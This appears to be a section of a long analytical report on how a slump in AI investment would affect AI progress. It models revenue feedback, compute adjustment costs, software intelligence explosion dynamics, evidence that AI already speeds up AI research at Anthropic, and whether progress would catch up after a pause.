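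This example assumes that chip progress slows at once, which is pessimistic for such a short slump because research already under way should keep chips improving for several years. Prices could also fall within months, so in the first year or two, AI companies with money to spend might get more compute per dollar than they would have in the boom.

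## Would slower progress reduce AI revenue and so cut investment further?

AI companies generally earn more revenue from better models, and that revenue helps pay for the compute to train the next model. A cut in investment could therefore lead to further cuts, because slower progress would leave companies with less revenue to spend on compute.

Most of the models described so far leave out this loop. Cotra's model and Whitfill and colleagues' forecast use a spending path that stays the same whatever happens to capabilities. The AI Futures Project uses revenue to help estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, but it also takes compute growth from a preset series. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead calculates investment within the model.

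### Investment in GATE

*GATE* represents the world economy with one imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner. Each year, the planner divides world output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides compute between training and inference. The planner tries to maximize the value of consumption over time, where consumption counts for 5% less with each year of delay.

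Hardware spending adds to a stock of compute that shrinks by 30% per year through failure and obsolescence. Better software makes every chip more useful, whereas better hardware helps only when someone buys it. This gives a simple equation:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency − 30% + new compute as a share of the stock

Software efficiency initially grows 70% per year. If nobody bought another chip, effective compute would still grow about 40% per year at first, as long as software research continued. Software progress depends only weakly on research spending. It follows a version of Jones's law with an exponent of 0.14 on that spending, so a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 1.4. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow it by a factor of 2.5.

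Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. The share starts to rise when effective training compute passes a lower threshold, grows with the logarithm of that compute, and reaches 100% at an upper threshold. If the thresholds are five orders of magnitude apart, each tenfold increase in compute between them automates a fifth of the tasks that people still did at the start. Inference can partly replace training. By default, using 100 times as much compute to run a model has the same effect as a training run ten times larger.

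Inference compute also determines how many "digital workers" can do the automated tasks. The tasks are complements, so the tasks AI cannot yet do limit total output. As automation raises output, the planner has more to invest in the next round.

According to Epoch AI's summary of *GATE*, however, investment comes before AI produces much value because the planner anticipates the returns from automating most work. The planner can use all of world output to pay for this investment. A bad year for AI sales would hardly affect investment in this model unless it changed the expected returns.

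### Cautious investors and higher costs

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with default settings, the model puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion per year, and automation could capture much of that value.

Potlogea and Ho then made the planner more cautious. They first assumed that it undervalues research by a factor of ten, since companies cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. This barely changed initial investment, but adding a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks cut investment to about 15% of world output. That is still more than 20 times what the four largest US cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. In a run that also prevented workers from moving to other tasks, the economy was growing 12% per year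 by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

Slow progress can also reduce investment by prolonging uncertainty. The planner starts with several possible automation curves, which are identical at first and then level off at different points. The planner can rule out the pessimistic curve only when AI passes the 30% mark. Slower compute growth would delay this, so the planner would stay cautious for longer. Real investors who fund AI in stages behave similarly.

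Adjustment costs are the other main brake. Chip factories and their suppliers cannot expand quickly, so *GATE* makes compute more expensive the faster the stock grows. If new compute equals a fraction x of the existing stock each year, the price rises by a factor of

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

where a is two years by default and χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. The table below applies this formula to a year in which purchases equal the existing stock.

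| χ | Cost of a dollar's worth of compute | Fall in new compute if spending halves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4.30 | 29% |
| 4 (default) | $10 | 23% |
| 5 | $24 | 19% |

Higher adjustment costs slow the growth of compute in the baseline, but they also reduce the effect of a spending cut, because the last dollars spent were buying very little compute. Falling chip prices in a glut would also reduce the effect of a cut. However, the default formula raises costs too steeply for recent conditions. Compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year, which by this formula should have made compute 24 times as expensive, yet performance per dollar improved. Halving spending would therefore probably reduce purchases by more than the table shows.

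Epoch AI calls the model's numerical predictions much less reliable than its qualitative ones, and Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than the planner would choose. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, recommends studying how taxes, subsidies and other distortions move investment away from the planner's choice, because these distortions could have large effects on timelines. The planner never has to borrow, and the model has no interest rates or competing companies. The model is therefore little help in estimating how a loss of revenue would affect a company that depends on lenders.

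### Revenue and the capability index

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project fitted a curve to the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer and the ECI. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue ∝ 10^(ECI/15)

If the index rises 15 points per year, revenue grows 10× per year. If that rate halves to 7.5 points, revenue grows about 3.2× (√10) per year. After two years at the slower rate, revenue would be 10 times its starting level instead of 100 times.

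The group warns that revenue also depends on other factors, such as the share of compute that serves customers and the profit margin on that service. Even if those stayed constant, the relationship between the index and revenue might not be exponential. The group also expects revenue growth to slow soon, and its median estimate of the current rate is 5–7× per year. Starting from 6× per year, halving the growth of the index would reduce revenue growth to 2.4×.

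Anthropic's recent accounts fit the tenfold trend. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

But revenue and the index both rose steadily over these years, so a curve based on the calendar date would fit about as well. A high score also does not guarantee sales, since OpenAI is missing its revenue target despite having one of the highest-scoring models on the index. If one company slows down while its rivals continue, it would probably lose more revenue than the fit implies, because its customers can switch to them.

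### How much of the investment does AI revenue cover?

Anthropic has gone from heavy losses to roughly breaking even. Its revenue covered 11% of its operating costs in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026, based on the revenue and operating losses that Daily Sabah reports. It made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half, or 55% of revenue.

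Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss, cited in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is a misleading guide to how much cash the company needs. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

Anthropic's future commitments are a more serious concern. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts them at $441 billion, while Daily Sabah reports more than $500 billion over a decade, much of which Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the compute. The larger figure averages over $50 billion per year, so if revenue stayed at its annualized second-quarter level of $46 billion, these payments alone would use up all of it.

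OpenAI depends much more on outside money. The cash it expects to burn in 2026 is nearly as much as its annualized revenue of about $50 billion, so revenue covers at most about half of its spending.

Across the industry as a whole, revenue equals a much smaller share of investment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenues total about $96 billion, or 13% of the $730 billion that the four largest US cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. If Anthropic's revenue has doubled since the second quarter, the share is nearly 20%. This comparison is rough because revenue must also cover staff and electricity. The cloud companies also earn revenue from their own AI customers, and they spend some of the $730 billion on things other than AI.

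Payments between AI companies and their suppliers can make the share of AI spending covered by revenue look larger than it is. Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $110 billion of cloud services from Amazon and about $114.5 billion from Google. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. When Anthropic spends this investment on renting chips, the cloud companies record it as revenue. Only payments from outside customers show how much of AI spending is covered by demand for AI rather than by investors.

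### The feedback multiplier

A simple formula shows how much the loop could deepen a cut. Suppose investors reduce compute growth by an amount Δ. Revenue then grows more slowly, companies invest less, and compute growth falls by a further g × Δ. This leads to another fall of g² × Δ, and so on. If g is less than one, the total cut is

Δ × (1 + g + g² + …) = Δ / (1 − g)

With g = 0.2, the total cut is 1.25 times the original one. With g = 0.5, it is twice as large.

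If investment from other sources does not change,

g = m × e

where m is the share of investment that AI revenue pays for and e is the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute. The tenfold fit gives a rough value for e. If algorithms improve 3× per year on a fixed schedule, effective compute grows 1.18 OOMs per year, as before, while revenue grows by one. Then e is 1/1.18 = 0.85. If algorithms depend on compute alone, all revenue growth ultimately comes from the 0.70 OOMs of yearly compute growth, and e is 1/0.70 = 1.43.

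| Share of investment paid from AI revenue | Multiplier if algorithms improve on a fixed schedule | Multiplier if algorithms depend on compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 6.7 | No finite value |

These values of e are probably too high, because they are calculated as if all revenue growth came from better models and none from wider use of existing ones.

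Even at a share of 20%, the loop can lengthen the delay substantially. Suppose a milestone is three years away in the baseline and investors halve compute growth. If algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, the loop lengthens the delay from 15 months to 20. If algorithmic progress depends on compute alone, the loop lengthens the delay from three years to seven.

Those figures assume that the whole series of cuts happens at once. But a company first has to train a weaker model, see lower sales and change its plans, and the change then takes another year or two to affect the supply of compute. One round of the loop could easily take two years or more, so in a three-year slump the multiplier would be at most about 1 + g. The delay barely changes the multiplier when g is small, but reduces it a lot when g is 0.7.

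The formula becomes unreliable as g approaches one, because a small error in g then changes the answer a lot. The multiplier is 6.7 at g = 0.85 and 20 at g = 0.95. At g = 1 or more, each cut causes another at least as large, so the series has no finite sum. The formula can give impossible results even at lower values of g. With a 50% share and algorithms that depend on compute alone, halving compute growth would eventually make compute shrink by 70% per year, far faster than chips wear out. Long before that, money from other sources would stop investment from falling further.

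The share m is also likely to rise. If AI revenue grows 3.2× per year and investment 1.7×, the share would rise from 20% to about 70% in two years. The industry would then depend less on investors and more on customers, so a fall in sales would do more damage than it would today.

Borrowing could make the loop stronger at any share. If a company can borrow two dollars for each additional dollar of annual revenue, losing one dollar of revenue reduces its budget by up to three dollars. The value of g therefore depends on how much investment changes when revenue changes, which the current share may understate.

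### What weakens the loop

Revenue can keep growing without better models because many potential customers barely use the existing ones. Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 per year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. This roughly 12× increase is close to the growth in revenue, which suggests Anthropic grew mainly by gaining large customers. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that over 30% of the world's 2,000 largest public companies now spend that much, so there is room for more. However, better models presumably attracted many of these customers, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay per use and can quickly cut back.

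Even the slower revenue growth in the AI Futures Project's fit, 3.2× per year, is well above the 1.7× growth in the cloud companies' capital spending. Companies might therefore still be able to pay for their present level of compute if progress slowed. The slowdown would mainly hurt those that had borrowed or signed contracts expecting 10× growth.

Cloud companies can also pay for AI with income from their other businesses, though their capital spending now exceeds what their operations generate. The forum post *Finance and AI Timelines* (2025) argues that in a bear market, investors would push AI companies toward profitable products and away from more advanced AI. One reply points out that work on leading models could continue inside large technology companies such as Google, or with government support.

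Investors also pay for what they expect AI to earn later. In October, reports suggested that Anthropic's planned share sale could raise up to $100 billion, enough for two and a half years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. Investors who expect large future profits may keep funding a company through a year of disappointing sales, as the planner does in *GATE*.

But expectations can change much faster than revenue. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed some of its finances. That drop is almost 11 times Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. If slower progress convinced investors that the largest profits would never come, they could withdraw their money well before sales declined.

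## What if the slump comes while AI is automating AI research?

When people do the research, a better model helps to produce the next one mainly by earning revenue. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement also makes them better at finding further improvements, so a company could keep progressing with less new money. But its AI researchers would run on the same chips as its experiments, so losing chips would hurt it more than if people did the research.

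Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how this feedback might build up. Early coding assistants speed up AI research a little. Later systems, which can also choose good settings for a model, speed it up more. Systems close to human ability could do the vast majority of the work, and a company could run millions of copies for much less than it costs to train millions of employees.

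### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) includes spending on compute, hardware research and software research, with AI gradually taking over more of the work. Davidson measures takeoff from an AI that could do 20% of the tasks in the economy to one that could do all of them. The "difficulty gap" is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first, so

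takeoff time = difficulty gap / growth rate of effective compute

| Case | Difficulty gap (OOMs) | Growth (OOMs per year) | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

Davidson very tentatively estimates that higher spending contributes about 0.5 OOMs of yearly growth in the decade before takeoff, cheaper compute 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. During takeoff, he estimates 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. The direct contribution of spending growth falls from half of the total to less than a quarter because AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

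If spending stopped growing at the start of takeoff and nothing else changed, takeoff would last 3.5 years in the median case instead of 2.7, a delay of about ten months. The true delay would be longer, because developing better algorithms also requires compute for experiments.

### When does software progress speed up on its own?

A more extreme possibility is that AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) work out when this would happen. They start from an AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 systems, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, and they hold compute constant from then on.

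They take the version of Whitfill and colleagues' growth law that includes labor and add a second equation for the feedback:

dS/dt ∝ (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

L ∝ S

S is the level of software, L is research labor and C is experiment compute. The second equation means that better software provides more AI labor. With C fixed, substituting it into the first gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα − β)

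Software progress accelerates only if λα is greater than β, which Davidson and Houlden write as r > 1, where r = λα/β. In this model, doubling research labor eventually doubles the level of software r times. If r is above one, the added AI labor more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about 60% odds that progress accelerates at first. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. If λα is 0.3, for example, each doubling takes 37% longer when r is 0.4 and 14% less time when r is 3.6. At the median r of 1.2, it takes 3% less time, which is very close to no acceleration.

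They estimate that full automation would also initially speed up software progress by 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, an 8× speedup in software with constant compute would make overall progress about four times as fast. They think there is a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

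If this is roughly right, AI would still progress faster than it does now even if compute were frozen after full automation. A cut in compute would slow progress more than a freeze. C does not appear in r, so a cut would not change whether progress accelerates, but it would make every doubling slower. A company that lost nine-tenths of its chips would have a tenth of the compute for experiments and could run a tenth as many AI researchers, so its research effort would fall tenfold. With λ = 1, the median initial boost of 8× would become 0.8×, and software would progress slightly more slowly than it did with human researchers.

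An r above one would help the company recover, but r would have to be well above one for the company to regain its earlier pace after a deep cut. At r = 1.2, with λα still 0.3, software would have to improve by about 20 OOMs before doublings were as fast as before the cut, and Davidson and Houlden guess that only 6 to 16 OOMs are physically possible. At r = 3.6, less than 5 OOMs would be enough.

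### How much would a tenfold cut slow takeoff?

Davidson and Houlden's main model also assumes that the company benefits from each software improvement immediately. In practice, the company first has to spend compute training a model with the new method. A modified version of the AI Futures Model from 2026 includes this step. In simulations of a tenfold cut in R&D compute during takeoff, the median slowdown factor is about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

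R&D compute here includes the chips used to run automated researchers, experiments, and final training runs, and all three fall tenfold. Both the scenario and its baseline hold compute and human labor constant after the first milestone. The factor of 6 is therefore the slowdown relative to a company with constant compute, and it would be larger relative to one whose compute kept growing.

Most models, including the older version of the AI Futures Model, Davidson's model and *GATE*, multiply a stock of training compute by today's software efficiency. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly but fails when it doesn't, because it treats FLOP the company used years ago as if they had been used with today's methods, which did not exist then.

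Suppose a company uses 100 units of training compute at an efficiency of 1 in the first year, and another 100 at an efficiency of 10 in the second. In the third year, it loses nine-tenths of its compute, and its efficiency rises only to 25.

| Way of counting | Effective compute before the cut | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit at the efficiency of its own year | 1,100 | 1,350 | 23% more |
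| All units at the latest efficiency | 2,000 | 5,250 | 2.6 times as much |
| All units at the latest efficiency, with earlier compute also cut tenfold | 2,000 | 750 | 63% less |

The second method understates the effect of the cut, because the company could not apply the new methods to 200 units of old training, and the third overstates it, because the company still has its best model and can keep improving it. Only the first method avoids both errors. Without the cut, another 100 units at an efficiency of 100 would have brought the total to 11,100.

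**From a stock to a flow.** The modified model therefore adds up effective compute as the company spends it:

dE/dt = T × S

E is now effective compute, T is the FLOP per year that go into training, and S is software efficiency. The growth rate of effective compute is g_E = T × S / E. When T falls tenfold, so does g_E, but E itself does not fall. After that,

d(g_E)/dt = g_E × (g_T + g_S − g_E)

where g_T and g_S are the growth rates of T and S. Once T is constant again, g_T is zero and g_E moves toward g_S. Progress falls by a factor of ten at first and then partly recovers, because each FLOP becomes more valuable as the software improves.

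The recovery can be slow. Suppose a company's effective compute was growing by 1 OOM per year from software alone, and losing experiments and AI labor reduces software progress to 0.4 OOMs per year. Effective compute then grows by 0.1 OOMs per year immediately after the cut, 0.18 a year later and 0.27 after two years. Over the first year, the company makes about a seventh of its normal progress.

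**The slowdown factor.** Call the long-run slowdown factor N, and compare the two companies when they reach the same level of effective compute. By then each is progressing at the rate of its own software, so g_E = g_S and

E = T × S / g_S

The company with the cut has a tenth of the training compute, and its software improves N times more slowly. To have the same E, its software must be 10/N times as good as the other company's at that point.

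Two things slow its software progress. With less compute, its research effort is lower by a factor of 10^ε, where ε is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. And because it needs better software to reach the same capability, it has already used up more of the easy improvements. If difficulty rises as S^β, this adds a factor of (10/N)^β. Multiplying the two gives

N = 10^ε × (10/N)^β

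and solving for N gives

N = 10^((ε + β)/(1 + β))

With ε = 0.40, the AI Futures Project's estimate for experiment compute, the formula gives these results:

| How fast improvements get harder to find (β) | Slowdown factor N |
|---|---|
| 0 (no harder) | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| Without limit | 10 |

At one extreme, software improvements never get harder to find. The company can make up for its missing training compute with better software, so only the loss of research effort slows it down. At the other extreme, the company cannot find any additional improvements and has to accumulate the same effective compute at a tenth of the speed.

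The formula also works for smaller cuts if 10 is replaced with the size of the cut. If a tenfold cut slows takeoff by a factor of 6, halving R&D compute slows it by a factor of 1.7, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 1.9.

The biggest source of uncertainty is the current rate of software progress, followed by ε. The model treats all training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger.

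### Would scarce compute stop the acceleration?

Davidson and Houlden's equations let labor replace experiment compute without limit, as long as there is enough of it. Many economists would object that some research steps cannot happen without experiments, however clever the researchers are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this objection with a standard formula. With equal weights for labor and compute, it is

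speed = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L and C equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution σ, introduced earlier, equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, and as L grows without limit its term shrinks to zero. The speed then approaches C × 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

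That ceiling is above Davidson and Houlden's median boost of 8×. But it is very sensitive to ρ, falling to 4× at ρ = −0.5 and 2× at ρ = −1, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of σ leave the right value uncertain. The ceiling is also proportional to compute. At ρ = −0.2, a tenfold cut in compute would lower it from 32× to 3.2×, so a slump could make a ceiling that was too high to matter start limiting the boost.

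*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* answers the objection by imagining an AI company with as much compute as today's leaders but a fifth as many employees, who are less talented and work 50 times more slowly. Most people would expect this company to find far fewer algorithmic improvements. The article argues that they should then also expect a company with far more and faster researchers than today's to find correspondingly more. Anyone who thinks faster labor would hardly help should also think the slow company would do nearly as well as a normal one.

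The weak point is the word "correspondingly". Companies have presumably hired enough people to make good use of their chips, so losing labor could slow progress more than adding labor would speed it up. In the formula above, with ρ = −0.2, dividing labor by 250 (fifty times slower and five times fewer) makes progress 33 times slower, while multiplying it by 250 makes progress only 7.6 times faster. The thought experiment is a good reply to people who expect almost no acceleration, but it does not show that acceleration would continue indefinitely.

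Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* raises another objection, that a software-only explosion is less likely if the most important algorithmic advances show their benefit only with a lot of compute. The MIT team's results on Transformers suggest that at least some do. The best answer is probably that AIs doing research could learn to predict from small experiments what will work at large scale, as human researchers also try to do, but nobody has shown that AIs can do this reliably.

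The objections about compute matter more in a slump than in a boom. A company that has just lost most of its chips may start takeoff close to the point where a lack of compute limits progress, which a company with plenty of chips might not reach until takeoff is mostly over.

### Has the feedback already begun?

The best evidence that AI has sped up AI research is METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR attributes most of this to AI, though Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

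People still direct the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mostly as assistants, Infobae reports, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

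Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment or see the unredacted report.

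The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which corresponds to attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That speedup requires a much larger increase in research labor. If compute supplies half of normal progress and has not sped up, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast as normal. With Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 on labor and no additional experiment compute, AI would have to multiply research labor by almost five.

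Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast when AI will reach the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
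| Extrapolate how much each ECI point adds to the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 |

The authors all now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

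The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7× or more in November. A result that surprising could mean that the model was wrong or that the 1.7× estimate is too high. If AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, its contribution is below 1.4×. METR's lower estimate of the total acceleration, which includes other companies' models, would imply about 1.3× even if AI's share were 80%. OpenAI's slow progress on long internal tasks, which Naam emphasizes, is also hard to reconcile with full automation in 2027.

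So the feedback has probably begun at Anthropic, but nobody knows whether it is strong enough to sustain itself or how much of it would continue if the company's compute stopped growing.

### A slump before the feedback or during it

Before AI does much of the research, a company that loses chips still has its human researchers. Under Tadepalli's model, a tenfold cut in compute with the same staff slows software progress by a factor of 2.8. Once AI does all the research, the same cut also reduces labor tenfold, and software progress slows by a factor of 10.

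The AI Futures Model gives a much smaller difference. If the tenfold cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown factor is about 5 instead of 6. In this model, additional labor adds little when experiment compute is scarce, so losing AI researchers along with the chips does little further harm. The actual difference depends on how well labor can replace compute, which is unresolved, but in both models research becomes more sensitive to a loss of chips as AI does more of it.

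The delay also depends on how much progress remains. An early slump slows both the progress needed to reach automation and the takeoff that follows, which is why a compute freeze in 2027 delayed the Automated Coder by nine years in Lifland's runs, while a freeze in 2029 delayed it by only one. A slump during takeoff affects a shorter period. If takeoff would last four years with a compute freeze, as in the 2029 run, halving R&D compute at the start would lengthen it to about seven years. The two results come from different versions of the model, so this estimate is rough.

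Takeoff may also be too short for an ordinary slump to affect it. In Lifland's baseline it lasts 16 months, while a loss of investor confidence typically takes one to two years to reduce the supply of new chips. If the AI Futures Project is right that automation will arrive in 2027, companies will automate their research mostly with chips they have already installed or ordered. A funding crisis early that year could then slow takeoff only if developers had to take chips away from research within months, either because they could no longer pay to rent them or because they needed them to serve customers. If automation is still five years away, the slower growth in compute after the same crisis would have time to delay it.

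## Would progress catch up once investment recovered?

How much of the delay remains depends on how investment recovers. The earlier formula for a temporary slowdown applies if compute returns to its old growth rate but stays below its old path. If spending instead jumped back to where it would have been without the slump, most of the delay would disappear.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, draws the same distinction for a pause in training. Developers might catch up with the underlying trend once the pause ends, or progress might resume at its old rate, in which case a two-year pause would delay capabilities by two years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

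### Recovery of growth or recovery of level

Suppose spending would have doubled every year but stays flat for two years. If it then resumes doubling, it stays two years behind its old path permanently. To rejoin that path in the third year, it has to rise eightfold that year.

The table below shows installed compute as a share of the baseline in these two cases. The calculation assumes that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, that no chips wear out, and that deliveries are immediate.

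| End of year | Spending starts doubling again | Spending jumps back to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (end of the slump) | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 30% | 80% |
| 4 | 27% | 93% |
| 5 | 26% | 98% |

If spending resumes doubling without making up the lost growth, compute ends up about 15 months behind the baseline. The delay would be the full two years only if chips had also stopped improving. If spending jumps back to its old path, compute is two and a half months behind at the end of year 3 and less than a month behind at the end of year 4. The purchases missed during the slump soon matter little because, on the old path, companies buy twice as much compute each year as in all earlier years combined.

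A complete jump back to the old path seems unlikely. After two flat years, the four largest US cloud companies would have to spend nearly five times as much in 2029 as in 2028 to return to the path implied by their recent growth. Suppliers would also struggle to expand so quickly. *GATE*'s formula for adjustment costs implies that compute bought in the year of the eightfold jump would cost ten times as much as on the old path. The formula overstates how steeply costs rise under recent conditions, but a sudden rush of orders would still raise prices.

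Construction time lengthens the compute shortage only if companies can cut back faster than they can rebuild. If defaults reduce deliveries within six months but new data centers take two years to build, the shortage lasts a year and a half longer than the drop in spending.

### Why software could grow faster than its trend

After a slump, researchers have used up fewer of the easy ideas than they otherwise would have. Under the growth law from earlier sections, algorithms therefore improve faster than they would have without the slump, provided research effort has returned to its baseline level.

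We estimate that after a three-year stop in compute growth, algorithms would be 2.6 times less efficient than in the baseline. This estimate uses the AI Futures Project's weights, λ = 1 and normal algorithmic progress of 3× per year.

- **If compute returns to its old level,** algorithms at first improve 1.5 times as fast as normal, measured in orders of magnitude. Half of the software gap closes in about 15 months. The total delay is only four months when compute returns, and it keeps shrinking.
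- **If compute returns only to its old growth rate,** research effort stays 2.7 times below the baseline. Algorithms at first improve at 55% of their normal rate, and the software gap widens from 2.6× to about 10×. The total delay eventually reaches the 2.6 years calculated earlier.

Software therefore makes up lost ground only if research budgets do.

Methods found during a slump can also become more valuable afterward, because they make every chip a company buys later more useful. Speech recognition followed a similar pattern. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, IBM had a reliable statistical system by 1984, but it took a mainframe all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, the same approach ran on home computers.

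Some kinds of knowledge come only from large training runs. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. During a slump, developers would also miss some of the revenue, user data and AI assistance that better models would have given them. AI Impacts also doubts that developers who stopped scaling up would find many more algorithmic improvements, since they already had strong reasons to look for them.

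### The overhang argument

Some critics of a deliberate pause in AI development argue that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so developers could suddenly train much larger models once it ended. AI Impacts defines this "compute overhang" as the extent to which leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. It can be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute.

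A reader's comment on *Against argument from overhang risk* puts numbers on the idea for a three-year pause. The reader assumes that hardware becomes 64 times better per dollar, that algorithms improve as much, and that developers become willing to spend eight times as much on a run:

64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 32,000

The hardware figure is far too high because it comes from one comparison of two gaming cards, repeated three times. At the measured 1.49× per year, price-performance rises only 3.3-fold in three years. With algorithms improving 3× per year, the product is 3.3 × 27 × 8, or about 700. Without a pause, effective compute would have grown 15× per year, or about 3,400-fold over the three years. The jump would still be very large but would leave developers about seven months behind the old path.

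*Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a pause would also reduce chip research, chip production, supporting infrastructure and the number of people entering the field. Many of these steps must happen in sequence, so working through the overhang could take nearly as long as ordinary progress. Several readers object that companies would still want chips to run existing models, and that existing commitments would keep chip research going for years. One thinks that capping only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. The disagreement is partly about what would be paused, since capping large runs would reduce chip demand much less than halting all AI development.

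History offers little support for a full rebound. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the trend, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and after the first jet-powered car took the record in 1963, the record rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

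Jet engines kept improving because racing cars were a negligible part of the market for them. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a fall in their purchases could slow the chip improvements that are supposed to accumulate during a slump. One reader of AI Impacts replied that other technologies may lack overhangs because they were limited by the pace of research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Both points are reasonable. As the section on chips showed, chips would probably keep improving through a slump of two or three years, but progress could slow in a longer one.

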